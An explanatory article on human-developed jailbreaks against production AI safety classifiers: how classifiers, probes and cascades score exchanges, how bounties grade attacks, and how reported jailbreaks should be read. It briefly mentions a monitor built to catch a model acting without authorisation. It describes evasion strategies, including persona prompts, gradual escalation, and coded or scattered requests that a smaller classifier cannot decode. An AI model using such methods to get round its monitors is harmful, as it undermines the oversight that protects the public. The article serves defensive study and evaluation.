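# Human-developed jailbreaks against production safety classifiers: methods, expertise and documented successes

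## Safety classifiers, jailbreaks and human red teaming

Large language models, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, are programs that have learned from a great deal of text to answer whatever a user types. They could write dangerous material, and their developers worry most about help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and, increasingly, with cyberattacks. One safeguard is a production safety classifier, a separate and usually smaller AI system that screens live conversations and can block a request or cut off an answer. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Red teaming is the authorised search for such weaknesses, and much of it is still manual. Gray Swan (2026), a security company founded by Carnegie Mellon University researchers, reports more than 23,000 red-teamers in the community behind its jailbreak challenges,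 which it runs alongside automated testing.

### Trained refusal and the classifier outside

The older safeguard is built into the model. Developers train the assistant to decline harmful requests, so the same network reads the request and produces the refusal. This safeguard is weak because developers also train the model to follow instructions. Kumari's *Explained* describes a jailbreak as exploiting the gap between those two objectives. Someone might present a forbidden request as role-play or approach it through a series of harmless questions. This doesn't change the safety training, but it can find a framing in which the model follows the instructions instead of refusing.

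A safety classifier produces a score, and when the score crosses a threshold, the system stops the exchange even if the assistant would have answered. Some classifiers score the prompt, some the answer, and some both together, while a probe uses the protected model's internal activations. Systems also differ in what the user sees when a classifier is triggered. On Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, the user gets a notice and a less capable model, Opus 4.8, takes over the request, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

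How much does the outside layer add? In the announcement of its first such system, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company described a test with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with only its safety training to rely on, blocked 14% of them; with classifiers around it, the same model blocked over 95%. Anthropic had filled the set with attacks that already worked well on current models, so the 14% is no estimate of how the model handled ordinary misuse. The accompanying paper, by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, has a second comparison, which used a sample of prompts that human red-teamers had written:

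| Safeguards on the model | Share of prompts that drew a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| No safety training | about 16% |
| Safety training only | about 14% |
| Safety training and an input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training, input and output classifiers | 0.5% |

The gap between the top two rows is surprisingly small. The starting figure is probably low because the red-teamers had reworded the questions so heavily. According to the paper, many prompts no longer asked for anything very harmful, and even an unrestricted model revealed little in response. Still, rewording doesn't easily explain the drop from 14% to 0.5%, because both figures come from the same prompts. Both comparisons are Anthropic's measurements of its own system.

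An attacker must therefore get the assistant to comply while keeping both the prompt and the answer from looking harmful to the classifier, and solving one problem can make the other harder. Some well-known jailbreaks solve only the first. "Many-shot" jailbreaking, for instance, fills the prompt with invented examples of an assistant complying, which works on unguarded models but leaves the harmful intent visible. Sharma and colleagues found no such attack among the successful ones against their guarded prototype. Disguising the request works better against the classifier, but the assistant must then work out what is being asked and still answer competently.

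A classifier is one layer of protection among several. In a July 2026 post on Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic also listed safety training, access controls and offline monitoring, so a later review of the logs may still identify an attacker who gets an answer. Classifiers also cover only chosen subjects. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the UK's AI Security Institute, Davies said the team took about five hours to jailbreak one model on biological misuse and about ten minutes on other harmful topics. Getting an assistant to produce a toxic rant may reveal a real failure of training without testing a classifier.

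### Universal and narrow jailbreaks

Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a prompting strategy that reliably gets past a model's safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a domain and draws out detailed, specific harmful information. Testers set different thresholds for "universal", with some requiring success on three quarters of the questions and some on all of them. A narrow jailbreak works for one request or one kind of task. Anthropic also uses the term "minor jailbreak" for one that unlocks only material in the "safety margin", the probably harmless requests that a developer blocks as a precaution.

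Developers worry about universal jailbreaks because they have in mind an attacker with malicious aims and little training who wants to carry out a long technical process. A single alarming paragraph would not meet any of this attacker's needs. The answers would have to be reliable, because the attacker can't check scientific claims, and detailed, because general knowledge is no use in the lab. The model would also have to help with nearly all of the many stages of the process.

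Breadth matters because an attacker needs a detailed answer on every step of a process. Suppose there are *N* steps and the attacker gets a detailed answer on each with probability *p*, independently of the rest. The chance of a complete set is then *p*^*N*. Sharma and colleagues use 60% for *p* in an illustrative model, based on their most successful red-teamer, whose reports together contained fully detailed answers to six of ten questions. At that rate, the chance of a complete set is about 8% for five steps and 0.6% for ten. A universal jailbreak raises *p* close to 1, so the length of the process no longer offers protection.

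The assumption of independence makes the defense look stronger than it is, though. Someone who has learned how to get one answer will try variations on the same method for the next, and several narrow jailbreaks together may cover questions that none covers alone. For this reason, the paper also adds up each participant's results over all reports. The model also leaves out a difficulty for the attacker, since a novice who receives ten answers doesn't know which are wrong.

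When Anthropic announced the successor to its first classifiers in 2026, it still called universal jailbreaks the greatest risk of real-world harm. That argument fits weapons better than hacking, because a weapon takes many steps, while a single unknown flaw in widely used software can be very valuable by itself. The severity scale that Anthropic drafted in July 2026 allows for this by letting assessors raise the rating of a narrow, unreliable technique if it has produced one sufficiently dangerous output. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, took a similar approach in the draft rating system it published in November 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the draft treats the gain in capability over existing tools as the most important dimension, and scope as one of three others. A jailbreak that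 works on many tasks would therefore rate low if anyone could get the same help elsewhere.

### What makes a jailbreak human-developed

A jailbreak is human-developed if a person devised the strategy by choosing how to disguise the request, noticing which attempts got through and adjusting the approach. That person may have had help from a language model. Some participants in Anthropic's first bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses, used other models to develop their attacks. In an automated jailbreak, an algorithm assembles or mutates prompts and keeps the ones that work, without a person directing it.

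Plenty of current work combines human and automated methods. FAR.AI, a security research nonprofit, built software that combines more than 60 publicly documented techniques, and ran it against four leading models with and without human direction. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that 1,000 randomly assembled attacks per model produced 63 universal jailbreaks on xAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, while just 500 expert-composed attacks per model produced 385 and 231. Human judgement clearly still made a large difference, at least in choosing among known techniques. Neither method found any universal jailbreaks on the other two models, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

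A footnote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that is harder to classify as human-developed or automated. No bounty participant had found a jailbreak that got one of Anthropic's newer test systems to answer all the target questions in nearly as much detail as an unguarded model. Expert red-teamers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for it, with "substantial effort and automated tools". The footnote doesn't specify which parts of the work were automated. Such jailbreaks seem fair to count as human-developed where people set the strategy, but they are weak evidence of what a person could do by hand.

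### From persona prompts to guarded models

The best-known early jailbreak is "Do Anything Now", or DAN, a persona prompt that circulated in 2023 and asked ChatGPT to play a character without rules. Sharma and colleagues count it as universal, but it only had to overcome the model's refusal training. In 2024 Microsoft researchers described Crescendo, which moves gradually towards a forbidden subject over several exchanges. In early 2025 models still usually had safety training but no safety classifier around them. That February Anthropic put a classifier-guarded Claude online for a week and invited the public to break it. During 2025 OpenAI adopted a two-stage design, with a fast topic filter followed by a classifier that uses more compute. As a rough indication of the effect on attackers, Davies reports that his team broke one model in about ten minutes with an attack that was already public,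 but needed over seven hours to break another released six months later. He credits targeted investment, including separate classifiers and extra training, more than models becoming generally more intelligent. His team had still jailbroken every model it had tried. By June 2026 classifiers had become prominent enough that an alleged bypass of one set off a US export-control order, which led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 for all users three days after its release.

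### How to read a reported jailbreak

Davies says that system cards (the safety documents developers publish with a model), academic papers and social media posts give conflicting impressions of how hard it is to break a model, from trivial to nearly impossible. Much of the conflict comes from differences in which system was attacked, how much the attack unlocked, and who has checked the result.

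**Prototype or deployed system.** The prototype that withstood more than 3,000 hours of red teaming in Anthropic's first bounty refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, too much for a commercial product. The improved version, which added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, was tested against automated attacks in the paper, not in that contest. The abstract reports both results close together, so readers can easily attribute them to a single system. A deployed product can also be harder to attack in one respect, because its developer can fix a weakness during an attack, whereas Anthropic deliberately left the classifiers unchanged throughout its February 2025 demonstration. Some tests fall between the two. Cunningham and colleagues ran their "production-grade" classifiers on a month of real traffic in a shadow deployment, in which a system ordinarily scores live conversations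 without acting on them. This provides good evidence about false alarms, but doesn't show how well the classifiers resist attacks in a finished product.

A screenshot of one harmful reply shows at most a narrow jailbreak, and even answers to a full set of questions may not show a universal one. Four participants got through all eight questions of the February 2025 demonstration, but Anthropic judged only one of their jailbreaks universal. It called another borderline, partly because its author had to feed the model pieces of the last answer. The novices developers worry about wouldn't have those pieces.

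Soon after Fable 5's launch, a security researcher claimed to have broken its safety controls. *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5*, in Daily Security Review, reports that the company replied within days that the demonstration did not bypass the classifiers. Both statements could be true, since a prompt can defeat trained refusal on a subject that no classifier covers. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and a developer's denial deserves less weight than its admission. Replication by a government institute or an independent laboratory is better evidence than either. Comparing companies is harder still. FAR.AI complains in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that laboratories have described their safeguards in their own terms and usually measured a model against its predecessor. The Frontier Model Forum's draft might supply a common scale for severity, but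 the forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the draft before then.

Investigating a reported jailbreak can also change how the result is interpreted. One report in Anthropic's first bounty looked like a universal jailbreak until investigators traced it to a fault in the surrounding software, which let up to 128 tokens (word fragments) through after the output classifier had flagged the answer. Sharma and colleagues reasonably do not count this against the classifier, though the same leak in a live product would have been just as useful to an attacker.

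Reports that no universal jailbreak was found need the same care, because they depend on the search as well as the model. FAR.AI found none in GPT-5.6 Sol, but AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports one that got the same model to assist with cyberattacks. The two findings are compatible because FAR.AI tried only combinations of publicly known techniques. FAR.AI also warns that a model can meet its minimal standard and still not be secure.

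## How a production classifier decides what to block

Anthropic's research papers describe two generations of its safety classifiers in enough detail to follow an exchange from the user's prompt to the end of the answer. The company calls them Constitutional Classifiers because their training starts from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Sharma and colleagues left some details out of the first paper to keep the system secure.

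### Rules and training examples

The constitution has a harmful part and a harmless part. In the published version for chemical weapons, the harmful part covers acquiring, producing, formulating and delivering the chemicals under the strictest controls in the Chemical Weapons Convention, and evading the checks on buying them. The harmless part is far longer. Besides household products and school chemistry, it lists phishing, counterfeiting and ransomware, because this classifier should flag only chemical weapons content. Some harmless entries use words from the harmful part in innocent contexts, such as purifying natural gas or scaling up agriculture, presumably to make the classifier less likely to flag text for its vocabulary alone.

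Language models then write the training examples. Anthropic uses a helpful-only model, one without safety training, because an ordinary assistant would refuse to write the harmful examples. This model writes questions that span the categories in the constitution, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Even a helpful-only model sometimes refuses, so a second model removes refusals that would otherwise be labeled as harmful answers and train the classifier to treat refusals as harmful.

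The examples so far are plain questions and answers, but real attackers rarely ask plain questions. The next step, augmentation, rewrites each example without changing its meaning or label. Software translates it, paraphrases it, changes the surrounding instructions or wraps it in a known jailbreak technique, often combining several of these changes. Sharma and colleagues also gave a helpful-only model descriptions of known techniques and had it invent new attacks, including long and multi-turn ones. They warn that poor examples can make the classifier worse, and recommend checking that each invented attack gets a harmful answer from an unguarded model.

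The last ingredient is a large pool of harmless prompts and answers, which keeps false alarms down. Anthropic collected it from outside contractors and did not use its customers' conversations. The harmless material also helps to catch attacks. An appendix to the paper reports that robustness drops when the constitution has no harmless half, probably because a classifier that confuses school chemistry with weapons chemistry needs a higher threshold to keep false alarms tolerable, which lets more attacks through.

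Anthropic first tried prompting a general-purpose model to judge whether each conversation looked dangerous. The paper compares Anthropic's trained classifiers with three prompted versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of which had 32 worked examples in its prompt. The trained classifiers caught more attacks than any of the three, added fewer refusals and cost less to run, although Anthropic had built them from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. Performance generally improved with a larger classifier, more training data and more kinds of augmentation. When a new danger or weakness appears, the developer can also revise the rules and generate new training data instead of collecting it by hand.

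### Scoring the prompt and then the answer

In the first-generation system, the prompt goes to an input classifier, a language model that Anthropic has fine-tuned (trained further for one task). The system wraps the whole prompt in a template that describes the task, and the model's prediction of the next token gives the verdict. The input classifier also blocks prompts that try to set up a code or otherwise disguise the reply, because the output classifier never receives the prompt and so could not interpret such a reply.

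If the prompt passes, the assistant starts to answer and the output classifier scores the text as it appears. Users expect to read along, so the classifier can't wait for the complete answer, though that would be easier. After every token, it estimates whether the whole answer will be harmful, including the part not yet written. It does this with a value head, a small extra layer that converts the model's internal state at each token into a number.

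Training needs a loss function, a formula for how wrong the classifier is, which the training process then tries to reduce. In slightly simplified notation, the one for the output classifier is:

*L* = *λ* × (next-token loss) + Σₜ BCE(*y*, *p*ₜ)

Here *y* is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it is not, and *p*ₜ is the classifier's estimate after *t* tokens. BCE stands for binary cross-entropy, a penalty that grows steeply as the estimate moves away from the truth. For a harmful answer, the penalty is about 0.1 for an estimate of 90%, 0.7 for 50% and 2.3 for 10%. The sum runs over every token, so training penalises wrong estimates from the start of the answer and rewards early detection. The first term keeps training the classifier to predict ordinary text, which guards against overfitting, and *λ* sets how much weight that term gets.

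Setting *p*ₜ to the highest score reached so far matches live use best, because the system can't take back a decision to stop. But the classifier then learns only from the single highest-scoring token in each answer, which can make training unstable. Sharma and colleagues start with the plain score at each token and shift gradually to the running maximum, completing the change three quarters of the way through training.

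A classifier that blocks an answer partway through may already have let the user read something harmful. To check this, the researchers took 10,000 complete answers to jailbreak prompts, of which the system blocked 96.7%. If the output classifier had blocked an answer, they cut it at the point where the classifier's score first crossed the threshold and had a language model judge the text the user would already have read. This fragment was harmful in 117 cases, or 1.17% of all attempts. These cases add more than a third to the 3.3% of answers that got through whole, so an evaluation that treats every blocked answer as safe would noticeably understate the leakage.

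### Judging both sides together

The weakness of this arrangement is that each classifier receives only half of the exchange. An attacker can scatter a harmful request through harmless-looking material, or have the assistant answer in terms that only someone who has read the prompt would understand. The output classifier then gives a low score to a text that appears to be about, say, food flavourings. Training the input classifier to block requests for coded replies covers some of these cases, but only when the request for a code is recognisable.

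Cunningham and colleagues replaced both classifiers with an exchange classifier. It first scores the prompt by itself, much as before. Then, as the answer grows, it scores each new batch of tokens together with the prompt. The system stores its calculations on the prompt, so the classifier doesn't have to process a long prompt again for every batch. The exchange classifier needed no special training because Anthropic's standard input classifiers worked well in this role.

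The change also helps against scattered requests, even though the input classifier already had the entire prompt. The assistant usually has to put the pieces together before it can answer, and the reassembled text often resembles the ciphers that the classifier has learned to block. In human red teaming, serious vulnerabilities per attempt fell by more than half, though the counts were small and the two systems guarded different Claude models.

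Part of the gap remains because seeing both halves of a coded exchange helps only if the classifier can work out the code, and the classifier is usually a smaller model than the assistant it guards. If the assistant can follow a disguise that the classifier can't, both the prompt and the answer will still look harmless. The exchange classifier also needed about 50% more compute than the pair it replaced, because a model the size of Claude 3.5 Haiku now had to score every answer, which a smaller model had done before.

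### Escalating the suspicious few

Almost all traffic is harmless, so running a compute-heavy classifier on everything wastes most of its work. In a cascade, a lighter classifier screens every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a better classifier. The first classifier can flag too many exchanges, because its false alarms use some extra computing time but the user never notices them.

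In the first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, the first-stage model cost about a third as much to run as the second, and about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. If running the second stage on all traffic costs 1, the first stage costs about 0.33 and the second about 0.10, for a total of 0.43. Although the first stage is cheaper per exchange, it accounts for roughly 77% of the total because it runs on every exchange.

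The cascade used 5.4 times less computing than the single exchange classifier. Less than half of that reduction came from using two stages. Anthropic had also moved to newer classifier models and improved the software that runs them, and the updated second-stage classifier alone would have cut computing to a third.

### Probing the assistant's activations

With three quarters of the cost in the first stage, the obvious target for savings was the first stage itself. It was a separate model that had to process text the assistant had already processed. As the assistant works, each of its layers produces activations, long lists of numbers that the system would ordinarily use once and discard. A linear probe reuses them. It multiplies every activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

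*p*ₜ = σ(*W* · *ψ*ₜ + *b*)

In this formula, *ψ*ₜ stands for the activations at token *t*, *W* for the learned weights and *b* for a learned constant. The part in brackets is the logit, a raw score that can be any positive or negative number. The sigmoid function σ converts the logit to a value between 0 and 1. A logit of 0 becomes 50%, a logit of 3 about 95% and a logit of −4 about 2%.

The calculation takes very little compute. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe using every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many. Using every layer gave the lowest attack success rate in their tests, about 1.4%, and probes on fewer layers did worse.

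A probe of this simple kind has two problems in live use, and the paper's two changes to its training address them.

The first problem is noise, because the system compares a new score with the threshold at every token and a single crossing ends the answer. In a sample of 1,000 Claude.ai exchanges from the earlier paper, answers averaged about 607 tokens. If each token had an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm, about 0.6% of answers that long would be cut off, more than ten times the refusal rate Anthropic eventually reached. *Logit smoothing* reduces the effect of isolated spikes by averaging the logits over the last 16 tokens. If fifteen of them are at −4 and one jumps to +8, the average is −3.25 and the answer continues, even though the +8 token alone would indicate near-certain harm. In live use, the system instead keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight,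 because this requires storing only one number.

The second problem comes from the labels. Each training example has one label for the entire exchange, yet the probe has to give a score throughout. Imagine two exchanges with the same innocent opening, one of which later turns harmful. An ordinary loss function would demand a high score on the opening in one case and a low score in the other, and the probe would settle near 50% on text that is in fact harmless. The *softmax-weighted loss* avoids this by making some tokens count far more than others:

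*L* = Σₜ *w*ₜ × BCE(*y*, σ(*z̄*ₜ)), with *w*ₜ = exp(*z̄*ₜ/*τ*) / Σₛ exp(*z̄*ₛ/*τ*)

*z̄*ₜ is the smoothed logit at token *t*. The weights *w*ₜ add up to 1, and tokens with higher logits get larger weights. The parameter *τ*, which Anthropic set to 1, controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest scores.

In an exchange with only three scored positions, at −4, −4 and 3, the weights are roughly 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998. If the exchange is harmful, the two low scores on its innocent opening add almost nothing to the penalty, so the probe can score the opening as innocent. If the exchange is harmless, the mistaken 3 gets nearly all the weight and the penalty is large. This suits a system in which one false alarm blocks the rest of the answer. Smoothing and weighting each reduced the rate of successful attacks when tested separately, and using both worked best.

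The probe was then tested against the two external classifiers from the cascade on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not in the training data. With all three set to the same false-alarm rate on general conversation, the probe did better than the first-stage model and almost matched the second-stage one. But it also flagged more harmless scientific requests, a drawback that would tend not to show up in a benchmark of general conversation.

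Averaging the probe's logit with the second-stage classifier's worked better than using either alone. Combining the two external classifiers helped much less because they tended to make the same mistakes. The probe and the second-stage classifier differ more in their mistakes, so a disguise that gets past one is less likely to get past the other. Anthropic also argues that attackers will find a model's internal activations harder to manipulate than its final output, which may be true but is a weaker reason for combining the two. The researchers chose the mixing weights on the same data they used for the test, which somewhat inflates the measured benefit, but equal weights performed nearly as well, so the effect can't be large.

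### The finished system on a million exchanges

The system that Anthropic calls production-grade puts these parts together to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe scores every exchange while the assistant writes. If its score crosses a first threshold, an external classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, scores the exchange too, and the system combines the results:

final logit = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

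If the probe gives a logit of 2 (88%) and the external classifier gives −1 (27%), the final logit is 1.10 − 0.45 = 0.65, or about 66%. If the external classifier had given −4, the final logit would have been −0.7, or about 33%. Neither score automatically overrides the other, but a score far from zero can outweigh one close to zero.

In the shadow deployment, which ran from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%. For a million exchanges, the figures are:

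| Outcome | Exchanges per million |
|---|---|
| Probe's score stays below the first threshold | 945,000 |
| Probe escalates to the second stage | 55,000 |
| Second stage lets the exchange continue | 54,500 |
| Second stage refuses | 500 |

Fewer than one in a hundred of the exchanges that the probe escalates are refused. If the probe refused every exchange it flagged, there would be 110 times as many refusals. A first stage that uses little compute is therefore acceptable only when a better second stage reviews what it flags.

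Anthropic describes 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues measured it on all traffic, which includes any real attempts at misuse. The difference matters little if such attempts are rare. If, for illustration, one exchange in 100,000 were a real attempt to get help with a weapon, a million exchanges would contain ten. Even if the system caught all ten, 490 of its 500 refusals would be false alarms.

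### What the newer designs saved

Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems, starting with their own rebuilt version of the first-generation design:

| System | Computing cost, first-generation design = 100 | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% |
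| Probe, then probe with external classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about 29 times less compute than the rebuilt first-generation system and more than 40 times less than the exchange classifier. It refuses only about a third less traffic than the first-generation system, and it refuses more than either of the designs in between.

Anthropic's headline comparison is an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. However, the older figure was the increase over an unguarded system in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals, and the classifiers covered only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied the same improved method to their wider CBRN constitution, the system refused about 1.74% of traffic. Measured from there, refusals have fallen by more than 87% since 2025, but most of that fall had already happened when Anthropic rebuilt the old design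 for the newer paper. Better training or different thresholds may explain why the rebuilt system refused only 0.073%, but exchange classifiers and probes can't, because it had neither.

The two cost figures in the announcement are not directly comparable because they are based on different guarded models. Anthropic says the first classifiers added 23.7% to computing costs and the new system adds about 1%. The first figure is an estimate from the company's own prices, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the guarded model. The second is relative to the cost of Claude Opus 4.0, a more expensive model, so the same classifier would add a smaller percentage. The relative costs in the table avoid this problem because they compare the classifiers with one another.

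### Setting the threshold

With all of these designs, lowering the threshold catches more attacks but interrupts more innocent users, and raising it does the reverse. A developer can therefore make almost any classifier look robust by accepting enough false alarms, so robustness figures mean little without the false-alarm rate. The prototype in Anthropic's first bug bounty was close to this extreme, refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic.

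Anthropic usually decides first how many false alarms it will accept. For the improved classifiers of 2025, Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of input and output thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits. On multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs, the guarded system's refusal rate could be at most 0.5 percentage points higher than an unguarded system's. It could refuse at most 5% of single-turn questions from WildChat, and its refusal rate on OR-Bench, a benchmark for excessive refusals, could be at most 5 points above the unguarded system's. For its newer exchange classifiers, Anthropic used a single target, a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat. Those classifiers refused less than half as often on production traffic, so WildChat only roughly represents what customers send.

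The first threshold in a cascade should be low, because an attack that scores below it never reaches the better classifier. Anthropic set the first threshold of its original cascade low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks in its own red-teaming data. The second threshold has to be higher, because anything that scores above it is refused.

An average also doesn't show which users get the false alarms. A rate of one in 2,000 is negligible for someone asking about recipes or spreadsheets. Chemists and biologists ask questions much nearer the boundary, and Sharma and colleagues found that the rise in refusals was more noticeable on chemistry questions. A stricter threshold would mostly affect the same people. In the invented example, suppose a system that refuses 500 exchanges per million catches nine of the ten real attempts, and that catching the tenth means refusing 1,000. Catching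 that last attempt would interrupt about 500 more users, many of them scientists doing legitimate work. Whether that is justified depends on how much harm a single answer could do, which can't be determined from the classifier's properties.

### OpenAI's topic filter

The first classifier in the two-stage design that OpenAI adopted in 2025 checks for a dangerous subject. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, describes it as a fast model that "determines whether or not the content is related to biology". Anthropic's first stage checks for signs of a jailbreak instead.

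A topic is easier to recognise than an intention, so filtering by topic suits a small, fast model. An innocent-sounding rewording of a dangerous question should still reach the second tier as long as it remains recognisably about biology. But harmless questions, such as biology homework, go there too, so the second tier's workload depends on how popular the subject is. In principle, a topic filter is also more vulnerable to requests disguised as a different subject, since the better classifier would never receive them. A first stage trained on disguised requests has some chance of catching them if the disguises resemble those in its training data.

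A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists system-level monitors as one of several layers, between the model's trained refusals and offline abuse detection. OpenAI built these safeguards on those of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so they may well still use the two-tier design. The company keeps some details in an internal report because they could help attackers.

One addition is a monitor that inspects Astra's written reasoning and actions in real time and intervenes when it detects severe misbehaviour. It is meant to catch the model acting without authorisation, unlike a classifier that screens users' requests. OpenAI runs it on all external use in which Astra operates tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost". Another addition works like an adjustable threshold, in that Astra can refuse a wider range of requests with both harmless and harmful uses when they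 come from users OpenAI has flagged as potentially high-risk. This spares most people the extra refusals, but it only works if OpenAI has flagged the right users.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI assumes that an attacker needs many answers. It is not very concerned about a single biological answer getting past one layer of safeguards, and expects refusals, blocks and bans to hinder the attacker enough. A universal jailbreak would undercut that reasoning. The jailbreak scores in the Astra card don't show how well the monitors would do against one, because OpenAI ran those tests on the model without its production classifiers.

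## How testers decide that a jailbreak has worked

Testers can easily record whether a classifier blocked an answer. If the answer got through, they still have to decide whether it would help an attacker, because a long and confident reply may contain nothing dangerous. Sharma and colleagues did this with rubric grading, in which language models compare the answer with what an unguarded model would have written. Anthropic kept the method for its later bounties, and FAR.AI has adapted it.

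### Grading a single answer

Testers begin with a fixed set of questions, ten in Anthropic's first bounty and eight in the later ones. Reports are comparable because everyone attacks the same questions, but the results depend heavily on which questions the testers picked. In the first bounty, only four reports contained a passing answer to the hardest question, while more than 30 contained one to the easiest. Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing questions that a real attacker would need answered.

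Suppose the forbidden question is how to bake a sourdough loaf. A helpful-only model answers it five times. Another language model picks out the key phrases in each answer, sorts them by topic and merges the five lists, keeping mainly what most of the answers share. The result might be a rubric of twelve topics, including how often to feed the starter, the ratio of water to flour, the oven temperature and the baking time. Each topic is worth one point, however many of its phrases an answer contains. The rubric leaves out words from the question, so repeating "sourdough" earns nothing. It also generally leaves out common knowledge and safety advice.

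The testers then score the helpful-only answers on the merged rubric. These answers rarely get full marks. According to Sharma and colleagues, most cover about two thirds of the topics, so the baseline for the bread question would be 8 points out of 12.

A jailbroken answer may be in another language or encoded, so it is decoded before grading. A language model reads the attacker's prompt and writes decoding instructions, which are applied in a separate step. Participants in the first bounty also had to submit decoded versions. Another language model then grades the plain English text by marking each topic as present or absent. It is instructed to ignore any request for a high score in the answer.

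In Anthropic's bounties, an answer passes if it scores at least half the average score of a helpful-only model, which is 4 points for the bread question. Because the "50% threshold" is based on that average rather than the rubric's total, a recipe could omit both the oven temperature and the baking time and still pass. This threshold is lenient if an attacker needs complete instructions. A failure to find universal jailbreaks is therefore stronger evidence that the classifiers work, but a pass on one question doesn't show that the attacker could have carried out the task.

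This grading does not test whether the instructions in an answer would work. The rubric is based on what the helpful-only model tends to write, so an answer can earn a point by repeating a mistake that the model usually makes. A correct but unusual method may earn very little.

### Counting high-risk vulnerabilities

Requiring a pass on every question would ignore attacks that come close. Cunningham and colleagues therefore also count high-risk vulnerabilities, which they define as attacks that answer more than five of the eight questions with at least half the baseline's score. Six passes are enough. They divide the number of these attacks by the number of queries that red-teamers sent:

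discovery rate = 1,000 × high-risk vulnerabilities / red-teaming queries

Red-teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in the rebuilt first-generation classifiers over 695,000 queries, or about 0.0187 per thousand queries.

Cunningham and colleagues prefer the rate of high-risk vulnerabilities to the raw count because some systems received much more testing than others. The production-grade system had one such vulnerability in only about 198,000 queries, or 0.00505 per thousand queries. This is a 13-fold improvement by raw count but about a 3.7-fold improvement by rate.

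Even that factor is uncertain, because it rests on a single discovery. If the production-grade system had been as vulnerable as the old one, red-teamers would have found an average of about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries. Assuming discoveries are random and independent, they would still have had a 12% chance of finding one or none.

The number of queries is also a rough measure of effort, because a query may be a prompt that someone spent an afternoon writing or one of a thousand small variations sent by a script. A participant who runs such a script without success lowers the rate without making the system any safer. The count includes only users who had more than 5% of their queries refused by the classifiers, because some people might have joined the bounty to get free access to the model, and their queries would also lower the rate.

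The rules also changed between campaigns. For the two-stage cascade and the production-grade system, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old ones, with their rubrics, to practise on. It also raised the rewards for universal jailbreaks and lowered them for attacks that answered fewer questions. The practice material probably helped the attackers, while the new rewards may have discouraged them from submitting an attack that worked on only six questions. It's hard to say which effect was larger, so the rates are most useful for showing large differences.

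### Estimating the hours

Red-teamers don't record their hours, so Anthropic estimates them from usage logs. It divides the logs into fixed intervals and counts a user as active for the whole of any interval in which they sent at least one query. With five-minute intervals, someone who sends queries at 10:01, 10:03 and 10:12 is counted as working for ten minutes. The estimate misses time spent thinking if the intervals are short and includes breaks if they are long.

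To choose the interval length for the first bounty, Sharma and colleagues asked participants how long they had worked. They received 69 responses, paying $50 for each regardless of the hours claimed, and picked the length whose estimate best matched the total reported. The resulting estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The "over 3,000 hours" in the paper's abstract is therefore a cautious figure, although the whole range would be too high if people overstated their hours. Automated traffic seems to have had little effect, since excluding queries sent much faster than a person could send them by hand changed the estimate by less than 150 hours.

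Cunningham and colleagues used five-minute intervals, so their totals may not be comparable with the earlier one. They estimate 1,736 hours for the production-grade system, or about 114 queries an hour. Few people could compose a new prompt every 32 seconds, so scripts or repeated submissions probably account for many of the queries. Participants separately estimated how long it took them to find a particular vulnerability and submitted those estimates with their reports.

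### When the same attack is and isn't universal

A contest needs a more exact definition of a "universal" jailbreak than people use in conversation. Davies describes one as a recipe for consistently getting harmful and accurate information, but gives no number. Sharma and colleagues wrote that it must work on the "vast majority" of queries, which Cunningham and colleagues, citing them, shortened to "a majority".

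In Anthropic's first bounty, a universal jailbreak had to get a passing answer to all ten questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* (2025) also had ten questions, but required a single prompt that worked on all of them from a clean chat. The following year, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the number to five and specified that the prompt must not trigger moderation. FAR.AI uses a much larger set and doesn't require a perfect score. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, the full report on its tests, count a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one of five domains, which means 54 requests. (Their results section says "greater than 75%", which would mean 55.)

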